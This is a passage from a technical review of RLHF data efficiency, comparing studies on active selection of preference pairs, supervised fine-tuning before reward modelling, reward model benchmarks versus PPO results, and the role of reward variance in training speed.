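The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which can't be quite right. If the SFT model already answers "Positive" to the question about water-rich foods, a better policy can't reliably beat it. If a tenth of the prompts were like this and the new policy won on all the others, its win rate would stop at 95%. Both curves would eventually have to flatten below 100%, so the projected saving could be too high or too low. For instance, if offline training leveled off at a lower win rate than exploration, no number of offline labels would match exploration.

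A large saving in labels can also mean only a modest difference in quality. If the offline exponent were 0.1, ten times as many labels would reduce the share of comparisons lost to the SFT model from 30% to 24%. A procedure that made the same six-point improvement without extra labels would count as a tenfold saving.

### What Hou and colleagues measured

Asghari and colleagues contrast their result with the work of Hou and colleagues, which they cite as showing that current methods gain little from much more preference data. This conflates two different experiments.

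The small gains came from adding prompts for policy training. Hou and colleagues used more than 200,000 of them with a fixed reward model and no new preference labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an even less encouraging result from 2025.

 In that paper's experiments, overall performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% and then 50%.

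In Hou and colleagues' experiment with math questions, best-of-N results generally improved as they added either questions or solutions to the reward model's training data. But they didn't run PPO against these reward models, so they didn't test whether the extra data improves a trained policy. They recommend training the reward model on as much varied data as possible and the policy on a moderate number of good prompts.

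They also found that, with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. DeepMind's policy had 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may gain less from online training too, unless the reward model also improves.

### When choosing pairs helps

Other experiments from 2026 give mixed results on whether choosing comparisons works better than sampling them at random. Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online direct preference optimization (DPO). Their selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were most unpredictable, then pairs with a large estimated gap in quality, but it had no consistent advantage over random pairs. With a strong open reward model as judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy reached a 77% win rate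 on harmlessness with random pairs and 73% with chosen ones. The selection rule also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy take about 20 times as long.

Selection prevented some severe losses of general ability in fragile runs. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which measured how varied the policy's answers were, not how unsure a reward model was about their quality.

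Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, provide a closer comparison. They also estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, but chose among answers from 30 different language models and used an AI judge. They then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset:

| Rule for choosing a pair | Policy's gain on four benchmarks, in points | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
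|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large gap, with random sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty produced a worse policy than choosing them at random. It improved the reward model by 1.9 points over random choice, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Choosing pairs with large gaps worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

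These results are compatible with DeepMind's. DPO has to train the policy on the labeled pairs, so a pair that would greatly improve a reward model may still be a poor one for training the policy. DeepMind's procedure selects pairs for these two purposes separately. The judge labels the pair on which the ensemble disagrees, while the policy also learns from the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. A developer using PPO can also choose pairs to label for the reward model alone, because PPO trains the policy on the reward model's scores for new answers.

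DEPO, the method Zhang, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), uses uncertainty differently. It tracks which kinds of answer pairs past comparisons have covered and adds a bonus to the training objective for less familiar ones. After three rounds with a simulated judge, DEPO's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.5% for ordinary online DPO.

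Repeating the cycle of collecting labels and training raised ordinary online DPO from 62.4% after one round to 72.5% after three, a gain of about 10 points. The exploration bonus added 1.6 points. Later rounds also brought more labels and training, so we can't attribute the whole 10-point gain to newer answers.

DeepMind's schedule would be hard to run with human labelers. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the models can't update until the last label in each round arrives. At one hour per round, that is 13 days of continuous work. Frequent updates also leave little time to catch bad labels, a problem OpenAI had in 2019. The periodic procedure is easier to run, but with an interval of 25,600 labels, it wouldn't have completed its first round by the time exploration reached 20,000 labels.

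## Supervised fine-tuning before reward modelling: a ten-by-ten experiment

All four of DeepMind's procedures started from the same fine-tuned policy, so they can't show what SFT contributed. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, varied the number of SFT examples and the number of comparisons, then ran PPO on every combination. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for both models and took all their data from StackExchange:

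| Stage | Number of training examples |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0, 50, 100, 250, 500, 800, 1,500, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 |
| Reward modelling | 0 (an untrained scoring layer), 50, 100, 500, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 |

Ten policies and ten reward models make 100 combinations. PPO used the same questions for each one, and GPT-4 graded the resulting answers to test questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

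### Where more data stopped helping

Better policies and better reward models generally led to better results after PPO, but Lu and colleagues report that the gains saturated among the five best policies and the five best reward models. If quality rose with the amount of data, saturation began somewhere above 800 SFT examples and 5,000 comparisons. Going from there to 10,000 examples and 100,000 comparisons brought no further improvement.

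Those numbers are low compared with the dataset sizes in earlier sections, but they may be poor targets because PPO training was short. It ran for 200 steps of 32 answers each, or 6,400 answers in total, a fortieth of the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Differences between good reward models may appear only after longer training.

GPT-4's grades may also have been too coarse to show the benefit of more comparisons. When the team repeated part of the analysis with larger Llama 2 models, the policy's grade rose only from 5.24 with 7 billion parameters to 5.35 with 70 billion. (The paper's table seems to have swapped the headings for policy grades and reward model accuracy.)

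The biggest problem for measuring the effect of SFT is that the reward models started from the SFT models, apparently matched by rank. A reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons would then also have started from a better SFT model than one trained on 500. The grid therefore can't separate the effect of SFT from the effect of more comparisons, or show whether SFT reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs.

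### A mismatch between the two models

Lu and colleagues think saturation happens because the reward model can't judge the policy's answers well. To test this, they had the best and fifth-best policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people with computer science expertise to choose between the answers. The best reward model disagreed with their choices about 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 35%). Agreement stayed between 60% and 61% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the team removed the questions that caused disagreement and ran PPO again, the results improved.

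The 40% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the reward model was only about 66% accurate on ordinary StackExchange comparisons, about 6 points better than on the policies' answers. The two policies were also fairly close in quality, which makes their answers harder to rank. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between people, who disagreed with one another on 27% to 37% of pairs in several of the earlier human-labeled projects.

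To find troublesome questions without human judges, the team devised a score called SEAM. For each question, it takes a set of bad answers and adds up

(policy's probability of writing the bad answer) × (how far the reward model scores it above a good one)

If the good answer scores 1.0, a bad answer that scores 0.4 adds nothing, because the reward model ranks it correctly. A bad answer that scores 1.6 adds 0.6 times its probability under the policy. The idea is that a reward model's mistakes matter only if the policy is likely to write the misranked answers.

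The team obtained the bad answers in three ways: asking GPT-4 to write 30 worse answers, taking 30 good answers to similar but different questions, or altering the wording of answers until the reward model scored them too highly. GPT-4's answers worked best. The altered answers worked worst because the policy would almost never write such garbled text.

Removing the worst-scoring 20% of questions before PPO improved results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Adding training data for both models based on the worst-scoring questions also worked better than adding the same amount for random questions.

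SEAM is a doubtful measure of how well a particular policy and reward model fit together, though. The final formula replaces the answer's probability with the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's length. This logarithm is more negative for unlikely answers, so, taken literally, the formula gives *more* weight to mistakes on answers the policy is unlikely to write. The worst 20% of questions by SEAM also overlapped by 64% to 72% between model pairs of different quality, when chance would give 20%. Most of these questions therefore seem to be hard for all the reward models.

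### A better starting point for PPO

SFT could help in three ways, the most direct being to give PPO a better starting policy. PPO learns from the policy's own answers, so some of them have to be noticeably better than others. Suppose one in 1,000 of a pretrained model's answers is acceptable. Sixteen samples then have a 1.6% chance of including an acceptable one. If SFT raises the share to one in ten, the chance rises to 81%.

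Finding good answers to reinforce is a bigger obstacle than the distance the policy has to move. Going from 0.1% acceptable answers to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats, far less than the 14 and 18 nats of OpenAI's final summarization policies.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, compared three starting points for PPO, all based on Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. They measured reward with a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the one PPO optimized:

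| Starting policy | Effect of PPO on reward |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | no significant gain |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons | marginal gain |
| Fine-tuned on 12,379 instruction demonstrations | much larger gain |

This may be weaker evidence that PPO needs SFT than it looks, because a different algorithm did raise the pretrained model's reward. In the team's method, also called SuperHF, the policy generates 16 answers to a prompt and is then trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty. The pretrained model could therefore generate answers worth reinforcing, but PPO failed to use them. PPO was also hard to tune. In the team's hyperparameter sweeps, only 15% of its runs raised reward, and 37% diverged.

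The larger gain from the instruction-tuned start didn't clearly produce better answers either. GPT-4 preferred the policy to its instruction-tuned starting model only 48% of the time, though it made just 20 or so judgements. Mukobi and colleagues suspect overoptimization.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly use GRPO or similar algorithms with task-specific scores, so they are only indirect evidence about PPO with a learned reward model. SFT helped most when the task required an unfamiliar format. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to call software tools over several turns. With GRPO alone, its reward soon fell to almost zero and stayed there, while a fine-tuned version improved steadily.

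*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with Llama when it wrote formal descriptions of business processes. Without SFT on the task, the sampled answers were all so poor that ranking them gave the algorithm only noise. Starting from SFT raised the syntax score by 0.262 but the score for meaning by only 0.036. The Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model was already a reasoning model, so both results support SFT on the particular task, beyond general training to follow instructions.

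SFT can also make the starting point worse. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that SFT before GRPO helped Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen models with lower scores than GRPO alone, possibly because Qwen's pretraining already included enough instruction-like text. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a customer support model gave text answers more often when GRPO started from the off-the-shelf version than from a fine-tuned one, but it matched the intended response type less often. The paper suggests this happened because SFT had passed on a teacher model's habits, which GRPO only partly reversed.

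Anthropic is the most important counterexample because it used PPO with human comparisons and its policies improved, even though it had replaced demonstrations with something close to prompting. PPO seems to need a policy that already writes recognizable answers, and demonstrations are only one way to produce one. A small model with an unfamiliar task probably needs them, but a large model with a good prompt may not.

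### Comparisons that resemble the policy's answers

SFT can also make the policy's answers and the answers in the comparisons more alike. A developer can sample answers from the SFT model and have people compare them, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's data. A developer who already has comparisons can instead fine-tune the policy to write like the answers in them.

The evidence for the second approach is disappointing. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on StackExchange answers and trained the reward models on comparisons from the same source, but the best reward model agreed with people about the policies' answers only about 60% of the time.

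Mukobi and colleagues trained their second starting policy to imitate the answers that labelers had preferred in the reward model's data. It had four times as many examples as the instruction-tuned model but gained much less from PPO. Another model they had trained on preferred answers from the same kind of data also performed poorly. They noted that most of these preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but still bad. Matching the starting policy to the reward model's data therefore doesn't help much if the policy learns to write bad answers.

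Sampling new answers for comparison has better support from Anthropic's controlled test of older and newer answers. However, the test changed the comparisons and kept SFT the same, and the newest answers came from policies already trained with PPO. It shows that relevant comparisons are probably more useful, but not that SFT is a good way to get them.

Heavy SFT could even make comparisons less useful by making the sampled answers too similar. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about a quality such as accuracy is proportional to

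p(1 − p) × (difference in that quality)²

where p is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Suppose two answers differ enough to produce a score gap of 1. If SFT halves the difference between typical answers, the gap falls to 0.5. The first factor rises from 0.197 to 0.235, but the second falls to a quarter of its old value. A developer would then need about 3.3 times as many comparisons to learn equally much about that quality.

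Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can narrow the range of a policy's answers and hurt later training. *PriFT* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning. One of them, DFT, produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning. The difference was clearest in how often the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts, which depends on the variety of its answers.

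In *RC-GRPO* (2026), models first trained on a mixture of good and bad attempts, each labeled with its reward, succeeded at more tool-calling tasks after reinforcement learning than models first given ordinary fine-tuning. The success rate was 49% instead of 35% for a Llama model and 85% instead of 46% for a Qwen model.

Neither experiment had people compare answers, so the threefold cost in the example above is only theoretical. A moderate amount of SFT may not cause the problem. With SuperHF's own algorithm, starting from the instruction-tuned model widened the range of KL penalties that gave both high reward and varied answers.

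### Better starting weights for the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so SFT could also help by teaching that model to recognize good answers before it is trained on comparisons. Two groups tested this in 2025 using Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model from each stage.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on two versions of Nvidia's small HelpSteer2 dataset, one with preferences and one with ratings, and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used about 350,000 comparisons, combining Tulu's preference data with Skywork's. They also created a harder benchmark, on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of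 four. The columns below use different tests, so only the differences within a column are meaningful:

| Starting weights | Small dataset, RewardBench | Large dataset, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| After Tulu SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| After Tulu SFT and DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| After all Tulu stages | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 83.2 | 72.8 |

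SFT improved the reward model in both experiments. With the small dataset, most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 65% to 85%, and hard chat questions, where it rose from 54% to 71%. Accuracy on easy chat questions hardly changed because the pretrained model already got 94% of them right. With the large dataset, accuracy rose from 83% to 90% on safety questions but fell from 61% to 58% on mathematics.

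Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 3 to 4 points, while Malik and colleagues found almost no change. Choosing a different model family can matter nearly as much as SFT. Among 40 chat models, the best alternatives to Llama of similar size improved scores by up to 14%, compared with 15.5% for adding Tulu SFT to pretrained Llama.

It's less clear that the SFT data has to match the comparisons. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Tulu's comparisons alone, those starting from Meta's Instruct version scored 69.4, compared with 63.5 for those starting from Tulu SFT, even though Tulu's preference data includes answers from the Tulu SFT model. Good general training apparently mattered more than familiarity with the answers.

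Starting weights also affect which answers a reward model favors. On 977 prompts with answers from eight language models, reward models ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models built on Meta's Instruct version scored better on benchmarks but worked poorly when used to train a Tulu policy with PPO, which is a reason to start the reward model and the policy from the same SFT checkpoint.

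### Fewer comparisons, or more relevant ones?

If good starting weights can replace some of the comparisons, SFT should help most when comparisons are scarce. The two experiments with Tulu weights fit that prediction. SFT removed 42% of the shortfall from a perfect score with the small dataset, but only 9% with the large one. The pattern would also explain why OpenAI saw little difference between starting weights for InstructGPT's reward model, which learned from at least about 200,000 comparisons. However, the tests, labels and tuning all differed, so dataset size may not be the reason.

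The saving in preference data is hard to quantify from Malik and colleagues' experiment because the choice of dataset affected scores more than the number of comparisons did. Reward models that started from Tulu SFT scored 66.7 with Skywork's 80,000 comparisons but only 63.5 with Tulu's 270,000. One that started from the pretrained model and trained on all 350,000 scored 64.9. The Skywork-trained model beat that score with less than a quarter of the comparisons, but its advantage may partly reflect the choice of dataset. The team also did most of its early tuning on the Tulu SFT model, which may have given it an advantage.

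SFT therefore probably reduces the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy on benchmarks, at least for small datasets, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. The evidence that it reduces the number needed for a good policy after PPO is much weaker. The relevance of each comparison seems to matter, but there is little direct evidence that SFT increases it.

A modified version of the ten-by-ten grid could help show whether SFT reduces the amount of preference data a reward model needs. A team would train reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons from the same dataset, using both pretrained and SFT starting weights at each size. It would then run PPO against each reward model, starting from the same policy each time, and have people judge the answers. If 20,000 comparisons with SFT weights produced as good a policy as 80,000 without them, SFT would have saved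 60,000 labels.

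## Reward models that score well on benchmarks and train poorly

A developer who can't afford to collect comparisons can download a finished reward model, but choosing one by its benchmark score can lead to a poorly trained policy, as it did with the reward models built on Meta's Instruct version of Llama. Malik and colleagues found that a RewardBench 2 score is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy.

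### Picking the best of 16 answers

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots. Most of the prompts test factual accuracy, following exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", mathematics, safety or staying on topic. Each of these comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

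The remaining prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have many right answers. On these prompts, a reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one and for keeping the scores of the right answers close together. Closeness matters for PPO because if "red" scored much higher than "green", training would push the policy to answer "red" every time, even though "green" is equally correct.

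To test best-of-N, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on seven public tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the team graded the top-scoring answer to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its top-scoring answers was 0.87, so the benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the variation in quality.

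The team chose a fairly weak policy for this because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked.

### Seventeen reward models in PPO

The team then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models. Each run started from the same Tulu SFT policy, used prompts from Tulu's preference data, and had a KL coefficient of 0.05. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A model that the Allen Institute had trained on Tulu's comparisons with DPO, which uses no reward model, averaged 60.3.

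| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that started from Tulu weights and saw Tulu's comparisons | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three that started from Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two that started from Tulu weights but saw only Skywork's comparisons | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
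| Three controls trained on data with reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. Much of that 1.2-point difference may be chance, because two of the nine had the same starting weights, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their policies still ended 0.8 points apart. The best policy of all, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

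Within the plateau, adding Skywork's 80,000 comparisons to Tulu's 270,000, with the other training settings the same, raised the benchmark score by about 8 points. But the policy averaged 60.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the two runs without the extra data. A developer who used only the benchmark to decide whether to buy more data would have overestimated how much it helped the policy.

The benchmark helps rule out very bad reward models. The worst control, which did much worse than guessing, lowered the policy average to 38.0. But higher benchmark scores seem to go with better PPO results only when the three controls are included. The correlation between benchmark score and policy average is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models and about −0.72 without the controls.

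Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each group of PPO runs, which may have made the plateau look flatter. A reward model that improved the policy and later ruined it would look as good as one that never harmed it. So the plateau shows that all nine reward models could produce a good policy at some point in training, but not that they were equally safe to optimize against for longer.

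The problem also appears on benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The team scored the 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and the Llama-based models were at or near the top each time.

### The wrong family or the wrong prompts

Of the reward models used in PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. It was trained on the same comparisons as some of the successful reward models and differed mainly in starting from Llama Instruct. The other two Llama-based reward models did a little better, but all three produced gains about 60% to 90% smaller than the gain on the plateau.

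Tulu and Llama Instruct are closely related because both were trained from the same pretrained Llama model. Malik and colleagues considered only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, so we can't tell from these experiments how a reward model built from a less closely related model would do. The reward model doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as PPO. Two of the nine reward models on the plateau started from a Tulu model that had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and the policies trained with them reached 59.8 and 59.9.

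The reason lineage matters so much is unclear. Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones were the best at choosing among 16 answers from the Tulu policy, so the problem wasn't just that they judged Tulu's writing badly. Overoptimization late in training doesn't explain it well either, because if the policy had improved and then declined, the best checkpoint should have kept most of the improvement.

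A mismatch in the scale of the scores could explain the gap, because it would change how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. The team partly tested this by lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325, and the gap remained. But that shifts the balance between reward and penalty only as much as multiplying every score by about 1.5, so it wouldn't have corrected a severalfold difference in scale.

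The two reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons lost less, between about a quarter and half of the usual gain. The team attributes this loss to prompts, because PPO used prompts from Tulu's data. That's plausible, and reward models trained on both datasets did fine. However, Tulu's data also contained answers from the Tulu SFT model, so the loss may come as much from not training on the policy's answers as from not training on its prompts.

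The size of these effects is uncertain because the evidence includes only three reward models from another lineage and two with other prompts. Still, the advice from Malik and colleagues seems sensible. They recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own SFT model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### A second pass through the same comparisons

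The same study tested whether a reward model can learn more by seeing each comparison again. The scores below are RewardBench 2 averages:

| Starting weights and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu comparisons | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
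| Tulu SFT, Skywork comparisons | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu comparisons | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch added 2.9 and 3.5 points in two cases, but only 1.1 and 0.3 points in two others. At the highest learning rate, every extra epoch made the reward model worse. A third epoch never clearly beat a second.

At a low learning rate, one epoch seems to leave some of the information in Tulu's 270,000 separate pairs unused. The 2,000 comparisons in the work of Gao and colleagues contain much less information, which may be why extra epochs did not help there. OpenAI chose a single epoch for InstructGPT, but each answer appeared in several comparisons, so one epoch already repeated the same text.

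Overfitting that showed up on the benchmark also did surprisingly little harm in PPO. The reward model that scored 49.8 after three epochs at the highest learning rate still trained a policy that averaged 60.2. A second epoch, which takes little compute, is therefore worth trying when labels are scarce, but a better benchmark score afterwards isn't evidence that the policy will improve.

### Larger reward models in 2024

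An earlier project at the Allen Institute had found much the same disconnect. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried to improve a reward model in two ways, with more data and with more parameters. The basic version had 13 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons based on AI ratings of separate qualities. The larger dataset mixed UltraFeedback with five others, and the larger model had 70 billion parameters. All four reward models then trained the same policy, Tulu 2 13B, on UltraFeedback's prompts:

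| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-16, in points | Math word problems after PPO | Average on all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The policy started at 46.0 on the math problems and 56.8 overall. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more data raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points but lowered the policy's average by 0.6. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters with the UltraFeedback data nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 but raised the policy's average by only 0.6.

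But an average over many tests can hide gains on some of them. The larger UltraFeedback model added 5 points on math word problems, while the larger mixture model did best on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. The larger UltraFeedback model was also less sensitive to the KL coefficient and worked well with a weaker penalty. A developer who cares about one skill might reasonably use a bigger reward model even if the overall average barely changes.

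Ivison and colleagues had already reported a similar finding about prompts. When they ran PPO on the math test's training problems, the policy scored as high as 62% with the 70-billion-parameter reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, PPO worked less well on math prompts from outside UltraFeedback than on UltraFeedback's own prompts, even though the math prompts were closer to the test. The team suspects that this reward model generalized poorly to prompts it hadn't seen.

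### The same ranking with different spreads

These results show that a reward model needs more than benchmark accuracy, but not what else it needs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer based on a mathematical analysis of training, which separates two properties of a reward model.

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward. It depends on which pairs a test includes, so a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark's answers and inaccurate on the policy's. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

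Reward variance measures how far apart they are. For one prompt x and policy π, it is

V = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where the policy samples each answer y, r̄ is its average score, and likely answers count for more than unlikely ones. An equivalent way to compute V is to sample two answers independently, square the difference between their scores, and take half the average.

Suppose the policy gives one of three answers. A is bad, B is good and C is slightly better, and two reward models rank them correctly:

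| Answer | Probability | Score from the wide reward model | Score from the narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Both reward models have perfect accuracy. The wide model's scores have an average of 0.461 and a variance of 0.204. The narrow model's scores have an average of 0.025 and a variance of 0.019, and nearly all of that variance comes from an answer the policy gives once in 50 attempts.

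To see what this does to training, give the policy one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. Gradient ascent then changes each logit in proportion to

(the answer's probability) × (its score − the average score)

With the wide model, the pushes on A, B and C are −0.226, +0.215 and +0.011, so the policy quickly moves from A to B. With the narrow model, they are −0.012, −0.007 and +0.020. These pushes are much weaker, and the push on B is negative because B scores below the average, which the rare answer C raises. If people value the three answers at 0, 0.9 and 1, the policy's true reward at first rises about 70 times more slowly with the narrow model.

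Best-of-N differs because it uses only the order of the scores. Both models pick C whenever it appears and B over A otherwise, so they give identical results. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N, whatever its variance.

### How variance limits the speed of training

For training, the central theorem gives a minimum time. If the reward model's variance, averaged over the training prompts for the starting policy, is V, then the time until the expected reward rises by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

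V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy reward, and for language models in general, not just policies with three answers. A tenfold drop in variance multiplies the minimum time by about 2.2, and a thousandfold drop multiplies it by 10. The actual time can be much longer, as in the example.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks towards zero along with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small when the variance is low. The gradient therefore can't grow fast, and the policy stays for a long time in a region where the expected reward is nearly flat.

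Two further theorems apply to simplified policies with a separate logit for every answer. The first shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can train it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one can train it fast. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one good answer far above the rest, even if it ranks the rest wrongly. The second shows that a reward model that trains one policy quickly can be almost useless for another. For example, a reward model that gives only one answer a high score can help a policy that sometimes writes that answer but not one that almost never does.

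These theorems show that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas PPO estimates gradients from samples and clips its updates.

Low reward variance could explain why the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-16 but did poorly in PPO. We would expect this result if they ranked the Tulu policy's answers correctly but gave most of them similar scores. Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and other features of the Llama-based models could have produced the same result.

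### Training a reward model on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia, an older language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM served as the gold model. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts with gold labels. For some of the prompts, the two answers came from the starting policy, and for the rest they came from UltraFeedback, which makes them off-policy. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its scores squeezed together so that the ranking stayed perfect but the variance fell. The team rescaled all the reward models to put their scores on a common scale:

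| Share of prompts with on-policy answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Squeezed gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

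The squeezed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Even the unsqueezed gold model, with a variance of 0.256, was slower at first than one of the learned reward models. But with longer training, the learned reward models stopped helping sooner, and some could make the gold reward fall. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. High variance therefore makes training faster, but the reward model must also be accurate for the policy to move in the right direction.

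The correlations come from only six reward models, and one of them was artificial. Among the five trained on comparisons, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together at every step, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The evidence that variance matters on its own comes mainly from the two versions of the gold model.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies, and no reward model was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward. The main experiments used RLOO, and some additional runs used GRPO. The results support the theory for these related algorithms but don't directly test PPO.

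### What normalization can repair

If low variance slows training, stretching the scores may help. Many training programs already normalize rewards, so the effect of stretching depends on how they do it.

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their variance. Dividing every score by one overall standard deviation helps when a reward model's scores are all on a small scale. It also gives the KL coefficient a more consistent meaning, because multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by 10.

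Random label errors shrink every score gap the reward model learns, and this kind of division can partly reverse that. Suppose people prefer one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If a quarter of the labels then flip at random, the recorded preference falls to 70%, and the learned gap falls to 0.85. Rescaling fully restores small gaps but not large ones, because the errors shrink large gaps by a larger proportion.

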